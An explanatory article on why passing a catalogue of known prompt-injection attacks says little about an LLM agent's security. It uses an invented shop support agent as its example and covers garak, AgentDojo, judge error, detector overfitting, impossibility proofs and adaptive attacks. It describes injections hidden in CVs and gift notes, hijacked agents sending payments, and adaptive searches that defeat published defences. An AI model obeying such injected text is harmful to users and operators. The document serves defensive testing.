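# Limits of known-pattern testing for LLM security: new attacks, multi-turn manipulation and layered defences

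## Prompt injection and how attack catalogues test for it

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model (LLM) follow an attacker's instructions. An LLM is a program that writes by repeatedly computing a likely next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far and adding it. Companies now build LLMs into software that answers customers or sorts email, so the models have to read text from strangers, some of whom write commands. The security non-profit OWASP ranks the main risks to LLM applications. In the August 2026 edition, practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running, despite a fairly low number of recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

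Many teams test for prompt injection with a catalogue test, which replays a fixed collection of known attacks against their system and scores the results. The scanners are free and a run takes little human effort. The output is a percentage, which people quote as though it measured security. How well the percentage reflects security depends on why prompt injection works and what the test counts.

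### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's LLM assistant. The application builds a single string from the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by the customer's message and anything the software has fetched to help with the answer, such as an order record. The developer thinks of the system prompt as instructions and the rest as data, but the model receives it all as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the model has no inherent distinction between instructions and data to enforce, because it only predicts the next token.

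Older systems had the same flaw, and engineers fixed it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a redesign had moved the commands to a separate channel by the 1980s. Databases had SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the visitor's input to the database engine in a slot that the engine never interprets as a command. David C doubts that LLMs will get an equivalent fix, and would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can always hope to talk into using its own.

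Chat models receive text with role tags, which mark each passage as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and developers train the models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models register these tags internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only from the tag's effect on the activations.

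They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. It gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, which labelled every word as the user's. The classification depended on the style of the passage and hardly at all on its label. In another 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion of roles was weakest and 70% where it was strongest.

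This work gives testers a useful distinction between two ways a model might resist an attack. The model might treat a web page as outside material and ignore any command in it, however the command is worded, or it might match the command to attacks from its training. Both methods produce the same visible result on a known attack, but only the first carries over to attacks not yet written. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on the second.

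Researchers can also measure how well a model separates instructions from data by looking only at its outputs. *ASIDE* (2025) uses a protocol with 9,160 pairs of an instruction and its data, which inserts an unrelated instruction into either part and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the extra instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data. The score shows the degree of separation, but it does not guarantee separation the way a parameterised query does.

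### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

A prompt injection can be direct, typed by the user, or indirect, placed in content that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a file. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who may never use the application, and the user is often the victim, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so.

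A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, for instance to get dangerous advice that safety training has taught the model to refuse. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, insists that the two need separate terms. Injection attacks an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters and needs no application around it. NIST uses the terms more loosely, listing jailbreaks alongside direct injection under direct prompting attacks, and many of the same tricks work for both. The distinction is still useful in a test plan, because a scan made up of jailbreaks can find no problems even though nobody has tried planting a command in the documents that the application reads.

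### A support agent

Prompt injection is more dangerous when the target is an agent, a language model that can call tools to do things such as send email or issue a refund. The model writes a tool request, ordinary code carries it out, and the result is added to the model's text for the next round. Each round can therefore bring in more text from outside, and a successful injection can make the agent take an action as well as write text.

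The running example is an invented online shop whose customer-support agent has tools for reading incoming messages, looking up orders and issuing refunds. Its system prompt states the shop's refund policy. As first built, the agent can look up any order in the shop's database and issue refunds without human approval. A customer who types a message that makes the agent refund an order outside the policy has used direct injection. A gift note on an order can carry an indirect injection if someone other than the customer asking for help wrote it. A customer who coaxes the agent into writing abuse has jailbroken it, which embarrasses the shop but does not transfer any money.

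The agent has passed 600 catalogue cases with no successful attack. That number, like every other number about this agent, is illustrative.

### How a scanner runs a catalogue

garak is a free command-line scanner for LLMs and the applications around them. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, modules that each send prompts designed to provoke one kind of failure. Some of them adjust to the target. The bulk of a catalogue, though, consists of static attacks, which somebody fixed in advance without regard to the system under test.

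For indirect injection, garak builds each prompt from a template with four parts: an innocent task, such as summarising a document; the document itself, such as a CV or a company report; a marker that shows where in the document the attack goes; and the injected instruction. The instruction contains a trigger string, a phrase that a hijacked model should repeat and that an ordinary summary would not contain. Because the parts combine freely, a few tasks, documents and instructions produce many test cases. One family of direct injections produces thousands of requests, even though garak implements only a subset of it. Optional modules then paraphrase, translate or encode the finished prompts.

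Next, a connector sends the prompts to the target, which can be a bare model or the web endpoint of a complete application. Only the endpoint makes sense for testing the support agent, because the bare model cannot issue refunds. LLM output varies between runs, so garak collects five replies to each prompt by default.

A detector automatically scores each reply, either by searching for the trigger string or by running a classifier. By default, a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit, according to garak's *Scan evaluation*. The report has a line for each pairing of probe and detector, which shows how many of the replies were acceptable and marks a failure if there was even one hit. A separate log lists the prompts that worked.

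These counts are used to calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is met. The rate depends on which denominator is used. If a scanner sends 100 prompts five times each, and 20 of the prompts succeed once each, the rate is 4% when counted by replies (20 in 500) but 20% when counted by prompts that worked at least once. Readers cannot tell what a reported rate means unless the report states which it counted.

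String matching can also misjudge attacks on agents, because it checks only the agent's reply, not its actions. The scanner records a hit if the support agent repeats a trigger phrase in a chat reply, even though no money has moved. It finds nothing if the agent refunds the wrong order and replies politely.

A second model can judge the replies instead. In *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) built a catalogue of 279 prompts from hacking competitions and published research, sorted them under six of OWASP's risk categories, and used an LLM to classify the outcomes. On a sample of 91 records, the LLM's classifications matched those of two human assessors 94.5% of the time and never mixed up clear successes and clear failures. This is accurate enough for sorting many replies. But the judge receives only text, and the attacker's words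 in that text could manipulate it too.

### AgentDojo: attacks on agents at work

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, took a different approach to scoring. Their benchmark puts an agent to work in a simulated office, bank, travel agency or Slack workspace, with working tools and made-up data. Each environment comes with user tasks, which are legitimate requests, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives the security cases of the first version:

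| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants money sent to another account. The file contains a placeholder, which the benchmark fills with the attack text, so the agent reads the bill and the attack together. Afterwards, a short program compares the state of the simulated bank with its state before the run. If the attacker's payment went out, the attack succeeded, whatever the agent wrote to the user. This check is deterministic, meaning that ordinary code applies a fixed rule, so injected text cannot manipulate it. Debenedetti and colleagues chose it over an LLM judge because an injection strong enough to hijack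 the agent might hijack the judge too. They also recorded the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, so that the attack could be placed in content the agent will open.

They report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. This rate means little without benign utility, since an agent that refuses every request would score zero. A low rate can also reflect a weak model. In the 2024 experiments, weak models often followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes one safeguard, which is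 to give the agent each injection task openly, as an ordinary request, and see whether it can complete it.

AgentDojo is still in use and now has more than 900 combinations of tasks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. AgentDojo's designers wanted people to keep adding attacks to it, but a team that runs only the supplied attacks is running a catalogue test.

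The support agent's 600 cases follow the same plan. The shop's testers wrote 20 ordinary customer requests and six attacker goals, such as getting a refund outside the policy or seeing a stranger's order. They combined these with five attack templates: two for the customer's own message and three for content the agent looks up. This gave 240 direct and 360 indirect cases, each run once. After each run, code checked the refund ledger, the log of order lookups and the outgoing messages. The attack success rate, counted by cases, was 0 of 240 for direct attacks and 0 of 360 for indirect ones.

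### What catalogues are good for

A catalogue is most useful as a regression test. The shop's developers will reword the system prompt, add a tool or swap in a newer model, and any of these changes can reopen a vulnerability fixed months ago. Replaying the same 600 cases after each change takes little effort. Because the cases stay the same, a new failure is due to either the change or chance, and a few reruns will usually show which.

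The same property lets testers compare versions of a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test the October 2024 upgrade of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the upgrade resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, but that attacks written for the new model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. CAISI's staff also spent several days improving the benchmark, which included fixing bugs in its scenarios. These fixes matter because a bug that makes the attacker's goal impossible to achieve is scored as resistance.

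Test scores are comparable only if the catalogue stays the same. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that scores are, by design, not stable over time, and that a newer version of the scanner will most likely give the same target a worse score. garak's *FAQ* adds that scores can't be compared between probes because they share no common scale. A team that wants to track a trend should therefore keep one version of the catalogue fixed for that purpose and run the newest version alongside it.

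Breaking the results down by the attacker's goal also helps. CAISI looked at five injection tasks with an average success rate of 57%. They ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, and the script task was among those that often succeeded. An average gives both tasks equal weight, so the shop's results should list leaked delivery dates and unearned refunds separately.

Finally, catalogues find known flaws at almost no cost. Published attacks are also free to attackers, who can exploit a system that falls to one without further research. A hit is solid evidence. Once someone has confirmed that the detector was right, an engineer can replay the logged attack until the fix holds. A pass is weaker evidence, and the shop's 600 passes directly show only that the attacks failed in those 600 cases on that day.

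## What a passed catalogue test shows

It takes a statistical argument to get from those 600 cases to attacks that nobody ran. Suppose each attack on the support agent succeeds with the same probability p, and that no attempt affects another. A single attack fails with probability 1 − p, so n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

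(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper bound is about 3/n. For n = 600, the exact formula and the shortcut both give 0.5%. "Below 0.5% at 95% confidence" means only that if the agent's true attack success rate were higher than 0.5%, fewer than one in 20 runs of this size would have no successful attacks.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) recommend that every safety evaluation report its uncertainty this way, which few do. They use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the two ends, so their upper limit for 0 successes in 600 is 0.6%. Most commonly used jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts. By the one-sided formula, 0 successes in 100 prompts is still compatible with a true success rate of 3%.

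The formula holds only if the cases are independent, are scored correctly, and come from the same population as the attacks the agent will meet. The shop can check independence and scoring and partly correct for problems with either, but it can't correct the sampling because attackers choose their own inputs.

### Fewer independent cases than 600

The 600 cases reuse 20 customer requests, six attacker goals and five templates. If a template fails when the customer asks about a late parcel, it will probably also fail when the customer asks about a missing one, so the later cases add little information. If the outcome depends only on the template, the shop has in effect run five independent trials, and the formula gives an upper limit of 45%. If it depends on both the template and the goal, there are 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5%.

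The true number is probably between 5 and 600, but a run with no successes can't narrow it down. New templates should therefore take priority over new customer requests. Running each prompt five times, as garak does by default, helps to catch attacks that work only occasionally, but it gives no information about other prompts. Public datasets have the same weakness. Beyer and colleagues point out that the prompts in AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests, are highly repetitive.

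### Successes that the scorer misses

A scorer can miss real successes and it can raise false alarms. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write down how both errors distort the result. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the scorer catches, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate is then, on average,

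TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If 600 attempts produce no reported successes, the reported success rate is below 0.5% at 95% confidence. The false-alarm term can't be negative, so the true success rate α is at most 0.5% divided by TPR. False alarms didn't affect this result because there were none, but the test may have missed real successes.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested scorers on 596 model responses that humans had labelled. Three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks. A classifier trained for the job caught 97.4% but raised more false alarms, and about one in six of the responses it flagged was not a successful attack. With the worst of the chat models as scorer, 600 test cases with no recorded successes would only put an upper bound of 8.3% on the true success rate.

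| Reading of the shop's clean run | Upper limit on the attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 600 independent cases, perfect scorer | 0.5% |
| 360 indirect cases alone | 0.8% |
| 240 direct cases alone | 1.2% |
| 30 independent cases (template and goal) | 9.5% |
| 5 independent cases (template only) | 45% |
| 600 independent cases, scorer catches 65% of successes | 0.8% |
| 600 independent cases, scorer catches 6% of successes | 8.3% |

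False alarms do matter when a test reports successes or compares two systems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had human labellers read 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed that 1,437 were. On a balanced sample of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance on average. The attack that sampled up to 10,000 responses per request gained the most from false alarms, because each response was another opportunity for one. The labellers saw only flagged responses, so the study provides much less evidence about successes the judge missed. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found that the measured success rate of the same attack differed by as much as 25% between them.

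These judges decide whether text is harmful, which is harder than checking whether money has moved. The shop's testers used code to check what the agent did, so their TPR should be close to 1 for the harms they thought of, but it is zero for the others. For example, if the code searched chat messages only for leaked order details, the agent could promise a customer a refund in a message and still pass the test.

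### Defences fitted to published attacks

Developers train many injection detectors on published attacks, and catalogues draw on the same publications. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this overlap inflates a detector's score. Fomin pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a language model. The classifiers were scored by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.996 under the standard procedure of testing on a random part of the pool, but 0.912 when Fomin left one whole dataset out of training and tested on that. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by between 1 and 25 percentage points.

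One reason to expect this is that each dataset has its own style. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, such as emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier can do well on these by recognising the source rather than the attack, and a second classifier identified a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the whole gap, because removing 14 of them barely changed the result. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. The losses were also hard to predict. The classifier caught 98.9% of one set of agent attacks when it used activations from Llama-3.1-8B, but none when it used activations from the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B.

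Unfamiliar formats can also cause false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) includes prompts formatted to look like tool output or padded with surrounding text. On these prompts, the detectors' main error was flagging harmless inputs, because they had learned in training to associate such formats with attacks. An agent like the shop's reads tool output all day, so a detector with this fault would keep interrupting ordinary work.

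Models trained to resist attacks can overfit in the same way. R2D2, a model trained against one automated attack, also held up fairly well against attacks that work on a similar principle. But Beyer and colleagues note that it remained vulnerable to an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt.

A team can produce the same effect by hand. If the shop's developers reword the system prompt until all 600 cases pass, those cases have become training data. The 0.5% limit no longer applies, because the formula assumes that nobody tuned the agent on the test cases. The team can apply Fomin's remedy on a small scale by keeping one family of attacks away from the developers and running it once, after the fixes. This gives a fairer estimate for unfamiliar attacks but, as Fomin stresses, it doesn't test the agent against an attacker who adapts.

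### An attacker who chooses the input

The zero-success formula is common in medicine. If 600 patients take a drug and none suffers liver damage, doctors can forecast the risk for future patients, because those patients will resemble the ones in the trial and nobody will select them for weak livers. The same forecast is unreliable for attacks on an LLM, because an attacker deliberately selects inputs that exploit its weaknesses.

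Suppose a gift note could take a billion different forms, and 1,000 of them would make the agent issue an unearned refund. The average success rate is one in a million, and a random sample of 600 notes has a 99.94% chance of containing none that succeed. But a customer who has found one of the 1,000 can keep sending it, with a success rate close to 100% until somebody notices. Let s(x) be 1 if input x succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let D(x) be the probability of drawing x for the catalogue. A catalogue test estimates the average, Σ D(x)s(x), while an attacker looks for the maximum of s(x), which is 1 if any input succeeds.

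Chouldechova and colleagues also argue that an attack success rate estimates a quantity that only a threat model can define. The threat model has to specify what counts as success, how the attacker's goals are distributed, and what resources and information the attacker has. For most catalogues, the distribution is whatever the compilers happened to collect. The shop's 0.5% therefore describes attacks that resemble its five templates, from attackers who don't react to the agent's replies. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested resisted known attacks but not those written for it, which shows how little such a figure may predict.

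In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) define worst-case robustness as the absence of any successful input within a stated distance of the original. A team can search for such an input directly. Finding one disproves robustness, but a failed search leaves the question open because it may have missed an input that works. In their experiments on defences that randomly alter the prompt before the model or detector reads it, even the strongest attack left more than 60% of harmful requests refused. They nevertheless expect the true robustness to be quite low, because the attack could add 20 tokens of its choice, which is enough to change what a request appears to mean. The randomness had made successful inputs hard to find without removing them.

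### Vassilev's theorem

A mathematical proof might settle the worst case even if testing can't. In May 2026 *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that, for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt can get past them. NIST's announcement in June presents the result as an extension of Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any finite set of consistent rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

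Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, works from a later version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The proof involves a policy, the set of prompts that the policy blocks, and a checker, which is a program that accepts a proof of a statement only if the proof is valid. Vassilev first argues that the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, since anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text. The proof then goes as follows:

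1. Choose a number n. For a blocked prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The only part of this program that changes with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the whole program is much shorter than n bits.
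4. If this program ever output a prompt x, then x would have a program shorter than n bits, and the checker would have accepted a proof of something false. So the program never outputs anything. The checker accepts no proof of the statement for any blocked prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

Up to this point the argument is essentially Chaitin's. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from it. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output x, and a guardrail can block x without proving anything about program length. Vassilev also takes x from the prompts that the policy blocks, so the prompts in the proof are ones that the guardrail stops.

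Vassilev's theorem applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, because the filter is a finite guardrail that blocks infinitely many prompts. There are true statements about program length that the filter's checker can't prove, yet no prompt gets past it. A proof that every guardrail fails must therefore include a condition that this filter doesn't meet. The natural condition is usefulness, meaning that a guardrail has to let ordinary requests through, but Vassilev's theorem doesn't include it.

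Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real models, which accept only prompts up to some maximum length, so the set of possible prompts is enormous but finite. The proof splits into two cases. In one of them, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker accepts a proof of the statement. But the theorem is that some true statement can't be proved by the checker, and a checker that correctly rejects proofs of a false statement doesn't show this.

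The conclusion may well be true even though this proof doesn't establish it. NIST sensibly uses the conclusion to recommend continuing to search for new attacks and update the guardrails, and limiting the damage when a guardrail fails. The case for that advice rests on how often people have broken real defences, not on the theorem.

### Filters that must let innocent prompts through

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that screens each prompt before it reaches an untrusted model. To be useful, the filter must accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out blocking everything. It must also run much faster than the model. They justify the speed requirement by noting that anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in the model's place.

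Their proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a fixed, long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the best-known design, the solver starts with a random number and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two large primes. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to compute the answer quickly. Cryptographers believe everyone else has to do the t squarings one after another.

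Ball and colleagues hide a harmful instruction in the random choices behind an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose between possible next words. They replace those bits with a puzzle and an encrypted instruction that only the puzzle's solution unlocks. Without the solution, the bits still look random, so the prompt looks like any other innocent prompt. They then construct a model that recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. The filter has to classify the prompt long before it could solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

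Unlike Vassilev's argument, this one does rule out useful filters, but only for a model built to have the weakness. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model's behaviour may be contrived. They prove that no fast outside filter can protect every possible model, which leaves open whether one could protect the shop's. They defend the result by noting that people once regarded a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts as a theoretical curiosity, before an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over 60 million dollars. A more ordinary form of the same imbalance also seems likely in practice. A small detector may be unable to interpret a language or an encoding that the large model behind it processes easily.

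They prove a similar result for filters that check the model's output, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. This result applies to outputs whose harm is hard to recognise. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise. Much of the harm the shop fears is easy to recognise, since ordinary code can compare a proposed refund with the order and the refund policy.

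### Violations can be confirmed, compliance often cannot

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a related problem with programs instead of prompts. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads the code and decides which may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. Every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

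Suppose a program must never open a safe. If it does, a record of the run up to that moment proves the violation, but a record of a thousand harmless steps doesn't prove compliance, because the program may open the safe on the next step. Reading the code doesn't always settle the question either. For example, a program might run some other computation first and open the safe when it finishes. That program complies exactly when the computation runs forever. A method that could certify every compliant program could therefore identify every computation that never finishes, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out.

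Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program searches for a counterexample and opens the safe if it finds one. It passed every test of up to a million steps, but nobody can certify it without proving the conjecture. Other rules are even harder to check. If the rule is that a program must not let a secret affect what it publishes, or that it must eventually answer every request, no general method can confirm either compliance or violation.

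A time limit makes all these questions answerable, but any checker that is always right must spend about as long as the time limit itself on some program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

To see how often this matters for programs that nobody designed to cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Watching the longest programs for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none at any length. Pérez-Acle then wrote programs aimed at eight gatekeepers. The one gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time limit was always right, and the other seven were always wrong. Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as adversarial rather than typical.

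These figures don't apply to prompts, but the same pattern makes catalogue results hard to interpret. A quick test can be perfect on a large random sample and still fail every time against an opponent who knows how it works. The asymmetry also applies, since one confirmed refund proves that the support agent is vulnerable, but no number of failed attacks proves that it isn't.

Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can block every forbidden program without judging every program correctly. It needs a list it can check, containing everything it must allow and nothing forbidden, and it may reject safe programs that aren't on the list. The component that vets extensions to the Linux kernel works this way.

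### What can be certified

Some narrow claims about prompts can be guaranteed for every input of a certain kind, including inputs nobody has tried. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave the first such guarantee in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, using a procedure called erase-and-check. It defends against attacks that add tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter.

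In the simplest case, the attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any version, the procedure rejects the prompt. One version must be the original request without the added tokens, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the procedure is certain to reject it with any ending of up to 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 21 checks cover all 10^100 possible endings of exactly 20 tokens.

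The guarantee covers a harmful request only if the filter recognises it without any additions. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues could certify detection of 92% of the harmful requests in their test set, while 97% of safe prompts still passed. With a small classifier they trained for the purpose, the figures were 100% and 98%. Because of the sampling problem, these percentages may not hold for requests outside the test set.

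The number of checks the procedure needs rises steeply as the attacker gains more freedom over where to place the added tokens. For a 100-token prompt, it needs about 2,000 checks if the added tokens can form a block anywhere in the prompt, and more than 10^20 if the attacker can scatter 20 tokens throughout it.

Later work mostly uses randomised smoothing. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs a detector on each, and averages the verdicts. If the detector flags nearly all copies of a harmful prompt, changing one or two tokens of the original can shift the average only slightly, and the defender can calculate the maximum shift. The certified radius is the largest number of changed tokens for which the prompt is still sure to count as harmful. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) does this by giving the model random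 subsets of the prompt's tokens. If every subset contains all the tokens, the method can't certify even a single change.

The certified radii are small so far. Chen and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the detector, certified an average radius of 2.02 tokens when the changes could be anywhere in the prompt. With Llama-3-8B, and an attacker who could change only a section added to the prompt, the average was 6.41.

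Some certificates also depend on assumptions about the attack. The original guarantee for SmoothLLM, a smoothing defence, assumed that an attack always stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that it usually does, and its guarantee is a probability. Readers of any certificate should check for such assumptions as well as the radius.

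If the support agent's detector catches a known attack in a gift note, a certificate could guarantee that it would also catch that attack with a few tokens added or changed. But the person who writes the note controls all of it, and can ask for the refund in words unlike anything in the catalogue. A guarantee that covers such a note has to come from limits on what the agent can read and do.

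## Testing with attacks adapted to the system

A customer who hides an attack in a gift note can write another note if the first one fails. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack to suit the system under test, using knowledge of its defences or its responses. Testing with adaptive attacks means searching directly for an input that works. The result depends heavily on who searches, so most of the planning goes into describing the attacker.

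CAISI's test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from January 2025, but its design is still worth copying. Red teamers, who attack a system to test it, developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment. They then ran the attacks on held-out user tasks, which they hadn't used in development, and the rise from 11% to 81% comes from those tasks. The red teamers therefore can't have reached 81% by fitting their wording to a few particular requests. The attacks also worked in the Slack, Travel and Banking environments, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the application.

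### Describing the attacker

Before the first attempt, testers should write down the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, which parts of the system the attacker can reach, and what the attacker sees after each attempt. They also need to set the attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets.

The attacker's goal should be specific enough for code to check. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user, and defined success for every case before trying any attack on it. The definition of success can greatly change the result. When success required achieving the attacker's whole goal, injections in their original wording succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 2.05% of tasks. In a separate test, a judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, and Sonnet 5 followed the injection on at least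 19.74% of pages.

An attack can succeed even when the agent completes the user's task. In one experiment, 194 attacks changed something in the agent's environment. In 182 of those, the agent also did what the user had asked, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Attackers usually do better when they know how the defence works, but not knowing may not hinder them much. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured this for MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from an injection, so MELON flags it. An automated search given no information about MELON still succeeded in 76% of cases with Llama 3.3 70B, because it happened to find text that worked only in the first run. Given a full description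 of MELON, it succeeded in 95%. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system, in line with the long-standing assumption in cryptography that the attacker knows the design.

An attacker's access can range from the model's weights to only its replies. The shop's customers see only the replies. But several injection detectors are free to download, so an attacker who guesses which one the shop uses can test attacks on a private copy and see how it scores them.

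The shop's testers settle on two attackers. The outsider writes gift notes, hasn't seen the system prompt, and learns only whether a refund arrived. The informed attacker has the system prompt, a list of the defences and a log of the agent's tool calls. Each gets 50 attempts per case.

### Searching for an attack

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by running them against the system, selects the promising ones, and updates the method for producing the next candidates. Human attackers follow much the same process as automated ones.

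Programs differ mainly in how they propose candidates. Gradient methods use the model's weights to calculate which tokens to swap, but they are unreliable on LLMs because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores of its own attempts. For most of the agent tests, Nasr and colleagues used a third method, in which an LLM reads earlier attempts and their results, then writes new attempts.

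A yes-or-no result can't guide the search while every attempt is failing, so in this method another LLM also graded each attempt from 1 to 10. But a search can exploit a graded score. In a test of StruQ, a defence that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the high score was not evidence of a weakness in StruQ. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. The shop can check its refund ledger to confirm whether an attack worked.

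Researchers tested 12 published defences. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The table covers seven of the defences and compares AgentDojo's standard static attack with a search for a successful attack, which made up to 800 attempts per case. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the search ran on 80 cases.

| Defence | What it does | Static attack | Adapted attack | Median attempts to first success |
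| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside content | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Classifier trained on known attacks | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | Classifier trained on known attacks | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary detector | 28% | 90% | 22 |
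| MELON | Compares tool calls across two runs | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | Classifier trained on known attacks | 0% | 71% | 46 |

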